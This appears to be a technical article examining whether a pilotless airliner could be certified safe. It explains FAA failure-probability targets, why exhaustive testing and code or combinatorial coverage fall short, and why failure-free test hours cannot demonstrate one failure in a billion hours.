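# Can a fully autonomous airliner be shown safe? The limits of exhaustive testing and sample-based evaluation

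## Setting the target: what has to be shown before pilots are removed

An autonomous airliner is a large passenger aircraft that would complete every flight without a pilot, even when something goes wrong. No airline operates one. Today's airliners carry two pilots, and the safety rules assume they are there. To remove them, a manufacturer would have to persuade a regulator, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, that the aircraft was safe enough. It would have to do most of this before the aircraft had flown long enough for its own record to show this. Regulators already define "safe enough" as roughly one catastrophe of any given kind in a billion hours of flight. That figure dates from the 1960s and applies to each kind of catastrophe separately, not to all catastrophes combined.

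### From autopilot to autonomy

An autopilot holds height, speed and heading, follows a stored route and, at suitably equipped airports, lands the aircraft. Its designers rely on two pilots to supervise it. When sensors disagree or conditions exceed the autopilot's limits, it can disconnect and leave the flying to the crew. An aircraft without pilots cannot hand over control this way, so its software has to produce an acceptable action in every situation the flight encounters.

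Suppose an oil-pressure warning comes on over the ocean at night. The pilots have to work out whether the engine or the gauge has failed, choose between a nearby airport with thunderstorms and a distant one with clear skies, agree a new route with air traffic control, and listen for other traffic on the radio. If no checklist fits what they see, they improvise. Without pilots, software would have to do all of this. In *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014), a National Research Council committee divided the work into sensing, perception (turning raw sensor data into a description of the scene) and cognition (using that description to decide). The committee thought that detecting an object was fairly easy for a machine, identifying it was harder, working out what it means for the flight (whether it is a landing pad or conflicting traffic, for example) was harder still, and predicting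 what it will do next was hardest. The committee also warned against designs that rely on a human as the last fail-safe when the autonomous parts fail.

The safety calculation also relies on pilots to respond correctly when something fails. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's official guidance on assessing aircraft systems, lets manufacturers take credit for what the crew will do after a failure. If the warning is recognisable, the workload is bearable, and the response does not demand exceptional skill or strength, the analyst may treat the response as accomplished. The FAA does not ask how often crews get it wrong, because it does not consider such probabilities feasible to estimate, so the pilot's response has no failure rate attached. Software doing the same job would come under rules that do attach one, unless regulators decided otherwise. Around 2020, in Aviation Week's *How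 To Demonstrate AI System's Safety*, Mark Roboff, who chaired an industry committee on standards for artificial intelligence, proposed instead judging the machine as examiners judge a pilot, by its schooling and by a check ride, which is a test flight with an examiner.

### How regulators grade failures

The analysis examines failure conditions, which are states of the aircraft rather than broken parts. For example, many different combinations of broken parts might cause the failure condition "loss of all pitch control". Engineers list the failure conditions, grade each by its worst credible effect, and then show that each one is rare enough for its grade. The FAA uses the grades below, plus a fifth, with no limit on frequency, for conditions that don't affect safety.

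| Grade | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on passengers | Effect on the pilots | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | Discomfort | Slightly more work | about 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins | Distress, possibly injuries | Significantly more work | about 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000) |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins | Serious or fatal injury to a few | Too overloaded to rely on | about 10⁻⁷ (one in 10 million) |
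| Catastrophic | Normally destroyed | Multiple deaths | Death or incapacity | about 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) |

Engineers calculate the probability as an average. They divide the number of times they predict the condition will occur over the whole life of every aircraft of the type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. The word "about" allows some slack, so a catastrophic condition with a calculated probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ can still be accepted. Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. The FAA counts several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. In August 2024, the agency issued a rule that applied these criteria more uniformly across aircraft systems, including flight controls and engines (FAA, *System Safety Assessments*, 2024).

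One column of the table describes pilots, and some failure conditions rate as major only because a competent crew can cope with them. If an aircraft had no crew and its software could not cope, the same condition would be catastrophic, and its permitted frequency would drop from about 10⁻⁵ to about 10⁻⁹ per hour. The list of failure conditions would also grow, because a misheard clearance or a badly chosen diversion, which is a crew error today, would be a malfunction on a pilotless aircraft.

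### Where one in a billion comes from

The FAA traces the figure to the certification of Concorde. British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and guessed that a tenth of those came from the design of aircraft systems. That gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system-caused catastrophes together. Checking a total is awkward, since nobody can say whether a design meets it until every system on the aircraft has been through the analysis. So the regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

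10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Sassofia (2024), a training firm's account of the European rules, describes the hundred as an arbitrary assumption. Accounts also differ on the starting figure. *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, a trade-press article in Vertical, starts from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s, takes the same tenth, and reaches 10⁻⁷ by requiring an improvement on the result.

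The computer scientist John Rushby gives a second derivation in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011). He starts from the verbal requirement that a catastrophic condition should not be expected to occur in the entire life of an aircraft type. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ flight hours. Suppose each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic conditions. If each condition has a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, it has a 1% chance of occurring during the life of the fleet, and the expected total across all 100 conditions is about one event. Rushby points out that recent types are built in the thousands, fly more hours a year and stay in service longer.

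What a larger fleet does to the sum can be seen in an example from Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two specialists in software reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. At roughly 3,300 hours per aircraft per year the fleet flies 10⁸ hours, so a condition with a rate of 10⁻⁹ has an expected count of

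10⁸ × 10⁻⁹ = 0.1,

and the chance of at least one occurrence is 1 − e^(−0.1), a little under 0.1. They thought this a reasonable thing to ask, because a critical system is only one of many on board. It does not look extravagant at all once the others are added back in. If a hundred conditions all sat exactly at their limit, the same fleet should expect ten catastrophes in 30 years.

Real fleets do much better than these limits require. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports that the world's commercial jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025. At that level of flying, a hundred failure conditions, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour, would produce about eight catastrophes a year. Boeing counts 31 fatal jet accidents from all causes in the ten years to 2025, excluding the Air India crash of June 2025, whose cause was still unclassified. Either most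 failure conditions are far rarer than the limit or there are far fewer than a hundred of them. The FAA says its probabilities are not accident-rate goals. It keeps the Concorde values because aircraft designed with them, together with the no-single-failure rule and engineering judgment, have proved acceptably safe in service. That is a good argument for using the values on similar aircraft, but a weaker one for using them on an aircraft that replaces the crew with a new kind of component.

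### Two kinds of failure, and what a test can say about them

The arithmetic so far suits parts that wear out, such as pumps and circuit boards. They fail at random, engineers have statistics on their lifetimes, and duplication greatly reduces the risk. If each of two computers fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target.

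A design fault, by contrast, is a mistake in the requirements, the software or the hardware design, so every copy contains it. It has no effect until particular conditions trigger it. Two computers running the same faulty program produce the same wrong output at the same moment, so the second adds no protection. Littlewood and Strigini stress that engineers cannot safely interpolate between tested inputs, because a tiny change in input can completely change the software's output. They add that building the function in hardware would not solve the problem, since an equally complex circuit can contain equally subtle mistakes. The FAA calls a design mistake an "error", which may cause a failure but is not itself a failure.

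A design fault can still be given a failure rate because, although the fault is fixed, the conditions that trigger it occur at random. The rate depends on the operational profile, meaning the situations a system meets in service and how often each occurs. A fault triggered only by severe icing together with a blocked sensor may never cause a failure at one airline but cause one within a year at another. Littlewood and Strigini therefore insist that tests used to estimate reliability must be statistically representative of real use. They knew of no way to calculate reliability in one environment from a result in another.

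The operating domain is the set of weather, airport, airspace and aircraft conditions in which regulators approve the system to work. The profile describes how often each condition occurs within that domain. A manufacturer could make its case easier by narrowing the domain, for instance to a dozen well-equipped airports in mild weather. But an aircraft at cruising height cannot stop when the weather worsens, so the manufacturer would still have to show that it can land safely from wherever it leaves the domain.

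A test also needs a test oracle, a way to decide whether the behaviour was right. For landing gear this is simple, because the oracle only has to check that the wheels are down and locked. It is harder for the oil-pressure warning over the ocean, where two experienced captains might choose different airports and both be right, or a choice might look sound until the storm moves. Checking against the written requirements does not solve this problem. Rushby distinguishes correct software, which does what its requirements state, from perfect software, which does what they should have stated, and notes that most software errors come from wrong requirements. An oracle built from the same requirements would miss those errors.

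A system can therefore meet the safety target without anyone being able to show that it does. Littlewood and Strigini raise this concern, and treat achieving a level of dependability and validating it as separate problems. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A test programme would be unlikely to find any given fault of that kind. Yet once in 5,000 years is about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, some twenty times too often for a fault with catastrophic effects. In practice, regulators accept design assurance for software instead of a measured failure rate. Design assurance is prescribed development and checking work, which is stricter where failure would be worse.

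### Two yardsticks

Success could mean either meeting the one-in-a-billion target for each failure condition or matching the safety of today's two-pilot airliners, counting accidents from all causes. The National Research Council's committee listed an "equivalent level of safety" among the regulatory barriers to autonomy, but applying that standard requires a baseline for comparison.

The newest official figures come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, which in July 2026 reported 85 accidents to scheduled commercial flights in 2025, or 2.2 per million departures. Four were fatal, or 0.11 per million, down from 0.27 the year before. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade body, counted 51 accidents in 2025, or 1.32 per million flights, of which eight were fatal. IATA includes unscheduled commercial flights, such as charters, and excludes non-fatal events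 below a damage threshold. Between 2024 and 2025, ICAO's count of fatal accidents fell from ten to four, while IATA's rose from seven to eight. Numbers this small make a single year a poor guide, so IATA's figure for 2021–2025, one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, is a better baseline.

Boeing's totals for jets work out at about 2.4 hours per flight, which makes IATA's rate roughly one fatal accident per 13 million flight hours, or 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is already below the 10⁻⁷ that Concorde-era regulators allowed for system failures alone. An autonomous airliner with a hundred catastrophic conditions, each exactly at 10⁻⁹ per hour, would meet the target for each condition but still have a higher fatal accident rate than today's airliners have from all causes. If removing the pilots raised the number of such conditions to a thousand, the permitted total would be 10⁻⁶, more than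 ten times the present rate. Conversely, an aircraft that could crash only through a single catastrophic condition, at 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, would miss the target by a factor of twenty but be nearly four times as safe as the present fleet.

The accident rate is closer to what passengers care about, and it credits an autonomous aircraft for every pilot error it avoids, but somebody has to choose the baseline. IATA's member airlines had 0.72 accidents per million flights in 2025, and non-members had 3.09. Jets also do better than turboprops. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) gives a five-year fatality risk, which expresses deaths as an equivalent number of accidents with no survivors, of 0.04 per million flights for jets and 0.12 for all aircraft. The baseline also changes over time. A decade ago, the industry had one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights. The per-condition target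 is steadier, and engineers can apply it to a design on paper, but it covers only the failure conditions somebody thought to list.

It would be hard to observe either 13 million or a billion hours of flight. One aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 1,500 years to reach 13 million hours. The world's entire jet fleet, at its 2025 pace, would take nearly 13 years to reach a billion.

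## Counting the cases: why exhaustive testing is impossible and what coverage measures instead

Engineers can test a very small system in every situation it could meet, but they can't do this for an autonomous airliner. The number of cases is far too large, and for much of a pilot's work nobody can even list them. A complete set of tests would be valuable because nobody can watch the airliner fly for a billion hours before approving it. It would require no statistics and no argument about whether the tests resembled real flying.

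### How the number of cases grows

A function that reads two 32-bit numbers, such as an airspeed and an altitude, can receive 2³² possible values for each, or about 4.3 billion. That makes 2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A computer running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) made a similar calculation for a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. At a billion per second, it would take about seven months. Faster machines therefore help when the number of cases is fixed, and 600 machines running at that speed could get through the 2⁶⁴ cases in a year. But every extra bit of input doubles the number of cases, and flight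 software has far more than 64 bits of input.

An autopilot also has to remember earlier readings to work out whether the aircraft is speeding up or slowing down. If the function uses the current pair of readings and the pair before it, the number of cases rises to 2¹²⁸, and a computer checking a billion cases a second would need about 10²² years to test them all. A system that reads its sensors 20 times a second takes 720,000 readings on a ten-hour flight, and a fault may depend on one particular sequence of them.

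Timing multiplies the cases again. Two programs of ten steps each, taking turns on one processor, can interleave their steps in 184,756 different orders, and three such programs can do so in 5.6 trillion. David Parnas, who had worked on software for military aircraft, explained in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) that if engineers cannot predict the order of outside events, they cannot predict the order of the computer's actions either. With several computers running at once, there is no longer a single sequence of steps to study. Parnas mentions a space shuttle flight that could not start because the wrong combination of sequences occurred.

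Conditions outside the computers are even harder to count. An engineer might describe a landing by 20 features, such as wind, runway length and surface, and allow five values for each. That gives 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion, and simulating them all at one per second would take three million years. The total also leaves out any feature the engineer did not think of, such as a maintenance truck stalled on the runway.

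### Why tests at a few points are enough for a bridge but not for software

Engineers don't test a bridge under every load, because if it carries 40 tonnes and 60 tonnes, they can be confident that it will carry 50. Parnas explains that continuous functions describe such structures, so a small change in load produces a small change in behaviour as long as the parts stay within their normal operating range. A wing's lift, for example, rises smoothly with its angle to the air only until the wing stalls. But designers can find out where the range ends and stay inside it.

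Littlewood and Strigini warned against interpolating between tested inputs because software is discontinuous. For example, a program that divides by the difference between two airspeed readings works when the left reading is one knot above or below the right, so tests of both cases would pass. But when the readings are equal, the program divides by zero and fails.

Safety margins do not carry over to software either. An engineer who is unsure about a beam can make it strong enough for twice the expected load. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this works only where there is an identifiable stress to increase. Software usually fails because a specific combination of events occurs, not because some load is too great, so success in a hard case does not guarantee success in an easier one. They therefore regard "stress testing" of software as an aid to debugging, not a way to measure dependability.

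Computer hardware is also digital and has an enormous number of states, yet serious design errors in it are uncommon. Parnas attributes this to repetition. Manufacturers build hardware from many copies of small circuits, each of which they can analyse and test exhaustively. Programmers seldom have a reason to write software that way. They can divide it into small modules, but the modules differ, interact, and all have to be right. Dijkstra estimated the chance that a program of N components is correct as roughly pᴺ, where p is the chance that any one component is correct. If a program has 1,000 components that are each 99.9% likely to be correct, it has a 37% chance of being correct.

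Dijkstra's best-known remark, which he drew from the multiplier, is that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs but "never to show their ...". Taken literally, it has exceptions. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that trying every input can prove a function correct if the set of inputs is finite. For example, a warning light that depends on three switches and has no memory has only eight cases to check. The remark is strictly true when some inputs remain untried and the tester treats the program as a black box, knowing nothing about how it works inside, because an untried input might then produce anything.

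The multiplier would perform only a negligible fraction of its possible multiplications in its working life, but its users needed all of them to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones would come up. Dijkstra concluded that engineers had to examine the device's internal structure. For software, he wanted programs structured clearly enough for people to reason about them and prove them correct. Testers use program structure for a more modest purpose, measuring how much of it their tests have exercised.

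### Covering the code

Coverage is the share of some defined set that the tests have exercised. In structural coverage, the set consists of parts of the program's code. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), written by engineers from NASA, the FAA, Boeing and the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, describes how this works in aviation. Testers write tests from the requirements, run them, and then check which parts of the code ran. If some code never ran, they have to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

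Statement coverage, the weakest measure, requires only that every statement run at least once. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of a line that divides z by x if x is greater than 1 and y equals 0. A test with x = 2 and y = 0 runs the division. But if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the same test would give the same result, so it would not reveal the mistake.

Stronger measures are based on decisions and the conditions within them. A decision is a point where the program chooses between two paths, and a condition is a true-or-false item the choice depends on. For example, a warning that should sound if the left sensor *or* the right sensor detects ice involves one decision with two conditions.

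| Measure | What it requires | Tests that satisfy it | A fault those tests would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Every statement runs | Ice on both | The program warns all the time |
| Decision (branch) coverage | Every decision comes out both ways | Ice on left only; no ice | The program ignores the right sensor |
| Condition/decision coverage | Every condition also takes both values | Ice on both; no ice | The program warns only if both sensors detect ice |
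| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Every condition is also shown to change the outcome by itself | Ice on left only; ice on right only; no ice | The warning stops when both sensors detect ice |
| Multiple condition coverage | Every combination of conditions occurs | All four combinations | None in this decision |

Multiple condition coverage is exhaustive testing of a single decision. It needs 2ⁿ tests for n conditions, while MC/DC can need as few as n + 1. For 20 conditions, that is 1,048,576 tests against as few as 21. Long decisions are rare, but they do occur in avionics software. Hayhurst and colleagues report a survey of 20,256 logical expressions from five airborne systems, in which 81% had a single condition, but 42 expressions had more than 15 and two had at least 36. Exhaustively testing one decision with 36 conditions would take about 22 years at 100 tests a second,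 while MC/DC could need only 37 tests.

Because of this saving, DO-178B, the industry's guidance for airborne software, specifies MC/DC for the most critical software, whose failure could be catastrophic. It specifies decision coverage for the next level down and statement coverage for the level below that. Rushby thinks the MC/DC rule has benefits beyond making testing thorough. Testers must write the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code, so they can reach full coverage only if the requirements are nearly as detailed as the code. Measuring coverage this way also exposes code that no requirement accounts for, which might otherwise run one day with unintended effects.

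A short program shows how much can remain after all this. Suppose the requirement is to warn the crew if their aircraft would reach the one ahead in less than 60 seconds, except below 300 metres. The programmer writes two lines:

1. Time = distance ÷ (own speed − speed of the aircraft ahead).
2. If time is less than 60 seconds and height is more than 300 metres, sound the warning.

The tester runs three tests, and the program gives the right answer in each.

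| Distance | Own speed | Speed of aircraft ahead | Height | Calculated time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 120 m/s | 100 m/s | 1,000 m | 50 s | Warning |
| 2,000 m | 120 m/s | 100 m/s | 1,000 m | 100 s | No warning |
| 1,000 m | 120 m/s | 100 m/s | 200 m | 50 s | No warning |

Every statement has run, the decision has come out both ways, and each condition has changed the outcome by itself, so the tester can report 100% on every measure up to MC/DC. But if both aircraft fly at 100 m/s, the program divides by zero. If the aircraft ahead is flying at 140 m/s, the calculated time is 1,000 ÷ (120 − 140) = −50 seconds. Since −50 is less than 60, the program warns the crew about an aircraft that is pulling away from them. A fourth test, at 2,000 metres' distance and 200 metres' height, would complete the exhaustive set for the decision but find neither fault, because both depend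 on the values of the speeds, which structural coverage does not measure.

### Covering combinations of inputs

Combinatorial testing counts combinations of factor values. The tester lists the factors that might affect the program, chooses a few values for each, and makes sure that every pair of values from different factors, or every triple, occurs in at least one test. For three on-off switches, four tests cover all the pairs: one with every switch off, and one for each of the three ways to have exactly two on. These tests include all four combinations of any two switches, but none has all three switches on, so they would miss a fault that occurs only when all three are on.

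The reduction in testing grows quickly with the size of the system, because each test covers many combinations at once. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a set of 13 tests that covers every triple of settings for ten on-off switches, which have 1,024 combinations. Ten factors with four values each have more than a million combinations, and 151 tests cover every triple. Tests chosen at random would need more than 900. Adding factors raises the number of tests only slowly, but each step from pairs to triples to fours multiplies it by roughly the number of values per factor.

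Whether pairs or triples are enough depends on how many factors must coincide to trigger a real fault. Kuhn and colleagues compiled the evidence from six kinds of software. The table gives the percentage of failures that needed no more than the stated number of factors. The collision-avoidance figures come from faults that researchers planted, and the rest come from naturally occurring faults.

| Factors involved | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security | Aircraft collision avoidance |
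|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 | not reported |
| 2 or fewer | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 | 53 |
| 3 or fewer | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 | 74 |
| 4 or fewer | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 | 89 |
| 5 or fewer | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 or fewer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Testing all pairs of values would have been sure to trigger only about half of the faults in the one system here that flies on airliners. Combinations of at most six factors were enough to trigger every fault in all the systems, and NIST's *Our Research Program* says the same of thousands of failure reports. On that basis, NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls testing of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", though it acknowledges that such testing cannot guarantee to find every defect. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared 295,624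 sets of tests on eight open-source projects in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, and found that the share of value combinations a set covered was a valid predictor of how well it detected faults.

These results make combinatorial testing a good way to find faults, but they don't support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. Failure reports cover only failures that somebody has triggered, so they will include few faults that need many unusual conditions at once. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that testing and use remove the simple faults first, and that the remaining ones tend to involve more factors. If a fault needs seven independent conditions, each present in a tenth of flight hours, all seven will coincide in about one hour in 10 million. That is a hundred times too often for a catastrophic failure condition, and a complete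 set of six-way tests might never trigger the fault.

The tester also has to choose which values to test. An airspeed can have billions of possible readings, but the tester picks three or four to represent them, and the guarantee applies only to those. The traffic-warning program takes two speeds, a distance and a height as inputs. With three values for each, there are 81 combinations, and nine tests can cover every pair of values. If the tester gives both aircraft the speeds 80, 100 and 120 m/s, those nine tests include equal speeds and a faster aircraft ahead, so they trigger both faults. A tester thinking only of overtaking might choose 110, 120 and 130 m/s for one aircraft and 80, 90 and 100 m/s for the other. The program would then pass all 81 combinations.

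*M³-Test* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems that answer questions about images, likewise notes that the guarantee depends on how testers divide the inputs into factors. Structural coverage is also less informative for learned components, whose behaviour comes from data, because exercising more of a network's artificial neurons does not necessarily expose more defects.

### Missing requirements, unlisted situations and uncertain answers

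Both faults in the traffic-warning program come from a gap in the requirements, which covered an aircraft being overtaken but not one at the same speed or pulling away. Tests written from the code would not help. As Hayhurst and colleagues explain, such tests cannot reveal that a requirement was never implemented, and the tester is tempted to treat whatever the code produces as the expected answer. A tester who copied the formula into a spreadsheet would calculate −50 seconds, expect a warning and mark the test as passed. Tests written from the requirements catch requirements that the programmer forgot to implement, but they cannot catch one that was missing from the document.

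On aircraft, most of the trouble seems to come from wrong requirements. In the incident reports behind Rushby's remark, essentially all failures of flight software were traced to requirements and none to programming errors. The evidence is limited, because manufacturers do not publish their internal data and outsiders learn only of failures that led to an investigation. If Rushby is right, though, aviation's existing testing and checking removes coding mistakes very well, and higher structural coverage would add little. The requirements for an autonomous airliner would also have to include what pilots now supply from training and common sense, much of which nobody has written down.

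Coverage of situations has a related weakness, because it is measured as a fraction of a list that somebody made. A test team can report that it has covered every listed kind of weather, runway and equipment failure, but it can't calculate its coverage of situations missing from the list. Some of these involve interactions between systems that engineers consider separately. Rushby cites an incident in which false signals that the thrust reversers had unlatched made the slats retract during take-off. (Thrust reversers help to slow the aircraft after landing, and slats are panels on the front of the wing that help it fly at low speed.) A team with one list of thrust-reverser cases and another of slat cases could complete both without testing that combination. The FAA certifies only complete aircraft and engines because of experience with such interactions, but Rushby doubts whether anyone can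 examine all the interactions in a modern aircraft.

Even a test that covers the right situation needs an oracle to judge the result, which Kuhn and colleagues consider the most glaring problem in the method. The simplest oracle is to watch for a crash, which would reveal the division by zero but not the false warning. Programmers can also build in assertions, checks that certain relationships always hold, such as "the calculated time is never negative". In tests of smart-card software, assertions found 80–90% of errors, but assertions work only for properties that somebody thought to state. A third option is to calculate the expected answers from a separate mathematical model of the system, though a model built from incomplete requirements will have the same omissions.

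For some of a pilot's tasks, no formula defines the right answer. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Joseph Sifakis (2026) distinguishes two kinds of system. In technical systems, such as an autopilot, a mathematical rule determines whether an output is correct for a given input. Other systems have sensory or linguistic inputs or outputs, which need interpretation. An autonomous airliner would contain both kinds, since it would have to hold a heading and also understand a controller's hurried radio message.

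Human judges could fill part of the gap, but the work would be slow. Covering every six-way combination of factors with four values each takes at least 4⁶ = 4,096 tests. If a captain needed ten minutes to judge each one, judging them all once would take about 680 hours. Under DO-178B, code counts as exercised only if the testers have compared its behaviour with a requirement. So before anyone could claim coverage for the software that chooses a diversion airport, someone would have to write a requirement that settles which choices are acceptable, including where experienced captains disagree.

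## Working out what a sample of failure-free tests proves

Engineers cannot test every case, so they test a sample and work out what it implies about the rest. If the sample resembles real flying and no failures occur, they can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. At the usual 95% confidence, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of hours tested. To support a claim of at most one failure in a billion hours, an airliner would need about 3 billion failure-free hours.

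### The 3/T rule

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. Its chance of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). If it fails once per 1,000 hours on average, it has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 hours without a failure but only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000. If a system gets through 3,000 hours, either its failure rate is below one per 1,000 hours or the testers saw a result that had at most a 5% chance of happening. Statisticians call this 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours.

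For any other confidence level C, the tester sets the chance of a lucky result equal to 1 − C and solves for the rate:

e^(−λT) = 1 − C, so λ = −ln(1 − C) ÷ T.

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, which gives the 3/T rule. At 99% the multiplier is 4.6, and at 50% it is 0.69.

| Failure rate to show (per hour) | Failure-free hours at 50% confidence | At 95% | At 99% | Time for 1,000 aircraft to log the 95% figure |
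|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 69,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 5 weeks |
| 10⁻⁷ | 6.9 million | 30 million | 46 million | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 690 million | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 1,000 years |

The last column assumes that each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year. Accepting a lower confidence level does not help much, since going from 95% to 50% reduces the required test hours only by a factor of about four. The same hours count towards every failure condition, so a hundred conditions would not need a hundred test programmes.

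Some systems, such as the equipment that shuts down a nuclear reactor, act only when called on. Testers count these demands instead of hours, and the arithmetic is almost the same. According to Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands requires 4,600 failure-free demands, and the same confidence in no more than one failure in 10,000 requires 46,000.

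### What a single failure does

If one failure occurs and nobody changes the software, the multiplier at 95% confidence rises from 3 to 4.7, so the airliner would need 4.7 billion test hours instead of 3 billion. With two failures it would need 6.3 billion.

Engineers would fix a catastrophic fault, and they could then no longer count the earlier hours in the same way. Littlewood points out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the earlier record puts no limit on how bad the new fault might be. The cautious course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the hours since the repair. The testers would therefore have to restart the count from zero even if the failure came after 2.9 billion hours.

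A system that meets the target may also fail the test. An airliner with a true failure rate of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 3 billion hours. Even an airliner ten times safer has a 26% chance. A manufacturer that wanted to be fairly sure of passing would have to build an airliner far safer than the target requires.

### How long NASA's engineers expected a test to take

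Two NASA engineers, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, made the best-known calculation of this kind for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is ten times stricter than the target for airliners. In a life test, engineers run several copies of a product until a chosen number have failed, and estimate the failure rate from the time this takes. If they stop at the first failure, the average length of the test is as follows.

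| Copies on test | Average time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli thought that the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies. Stopping at the first failure is also a poor way to tell good systems from bad ones. If testers set the pass mark so that a system meeting the requirement has a 5% chance of being rejected, a system ten times worse has a better than even chance of being accepted. Waiting for three failures cuts that chance to about 1%, but the test then takes 342 years on average, even with 10,000 copies.

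Software engineers often measure failures per input instead of per hour. A flight-control computer typically reads its inputs at least ten times a second, which makes 360,000 sets of inputs in a ten-hour flight. To have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during the flight, it must fail on no more than

10⁻⁹ ÷ 360,000 = 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵

of its inputs, or about one in 360 trillion.

### Counting the faults found along the way

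Programs usually improve during testing because engineers fix the faults they find. A reliability growth model uses the record of past failures to estimate the program's current and future reliability. If engineers could watch the failure rate fall for a while and then extrapolate, they could test for less time.

Butler and Finelli tried it with data from Nagel and Skrivan, who had measured the failure rates of six programs as they removed faults one at a time. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six stages. A straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted the data well, with each repair cutting the failure rate by about three quarters. If the trend continued, the failure rate would reach 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input after 23 repairs.

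Engineers would have to see each of the 23 faults before they could fix it. On this trend, the 23rd would cause a failure on about one input in 107 trillion. At ten inputs a second, it would take 340,000 years on average to appear. Across the six programs, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. At the target failure rate, a direct test would take 1.14 million years on average to produce one failure. For the first program, the growth model shortens that wait only by a factor of about three, because the last faults that need removing are nearly as rare as the failures the target allows. The model's estimates also depend on a trend fitted to six points continuing across eleven more orders of magnitude.

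Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern of diminishing returns in tests of a military-style command and control system. They applied a growth model after about every ten failures to estimate the mean time to the next failure.

| Failures so far | Total running time (seconds) | Estimated mean time to next failure (seconds) | Running time ÷ mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
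| 60 | 12,560 | 393 | 32 |
| 80 | 20,567 | 490 | 42 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 120 | 56,485 | 896 | 63 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. After nearly 21 hours of running, the program's expected time to the next failure was still only about 18 minutes. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults differ greatly in how often they cause failures. The faults that cause the most failures show up early, so those that remain are harder to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less.

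Littlewood reproduces data from nine IBM products that show how widely faults differ in how often they appear. Some are the once-in-5,000-years faults mentioned earlier, while the most troublesome class appeared about every 19 months and made up at most 1.1% of the faults in any product.

### Systems that engineers can test quickly enough

A system that seldom has to act takes much less time to test. If a computer handles one input an hour, and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, they can cover years of service in a few hours. Butler and Finelli worked out the average wait for one failure at several input rates, keeping the same target and allowing a tenth of a second per test.

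| Inputs in service | Average testing time to see one failure |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

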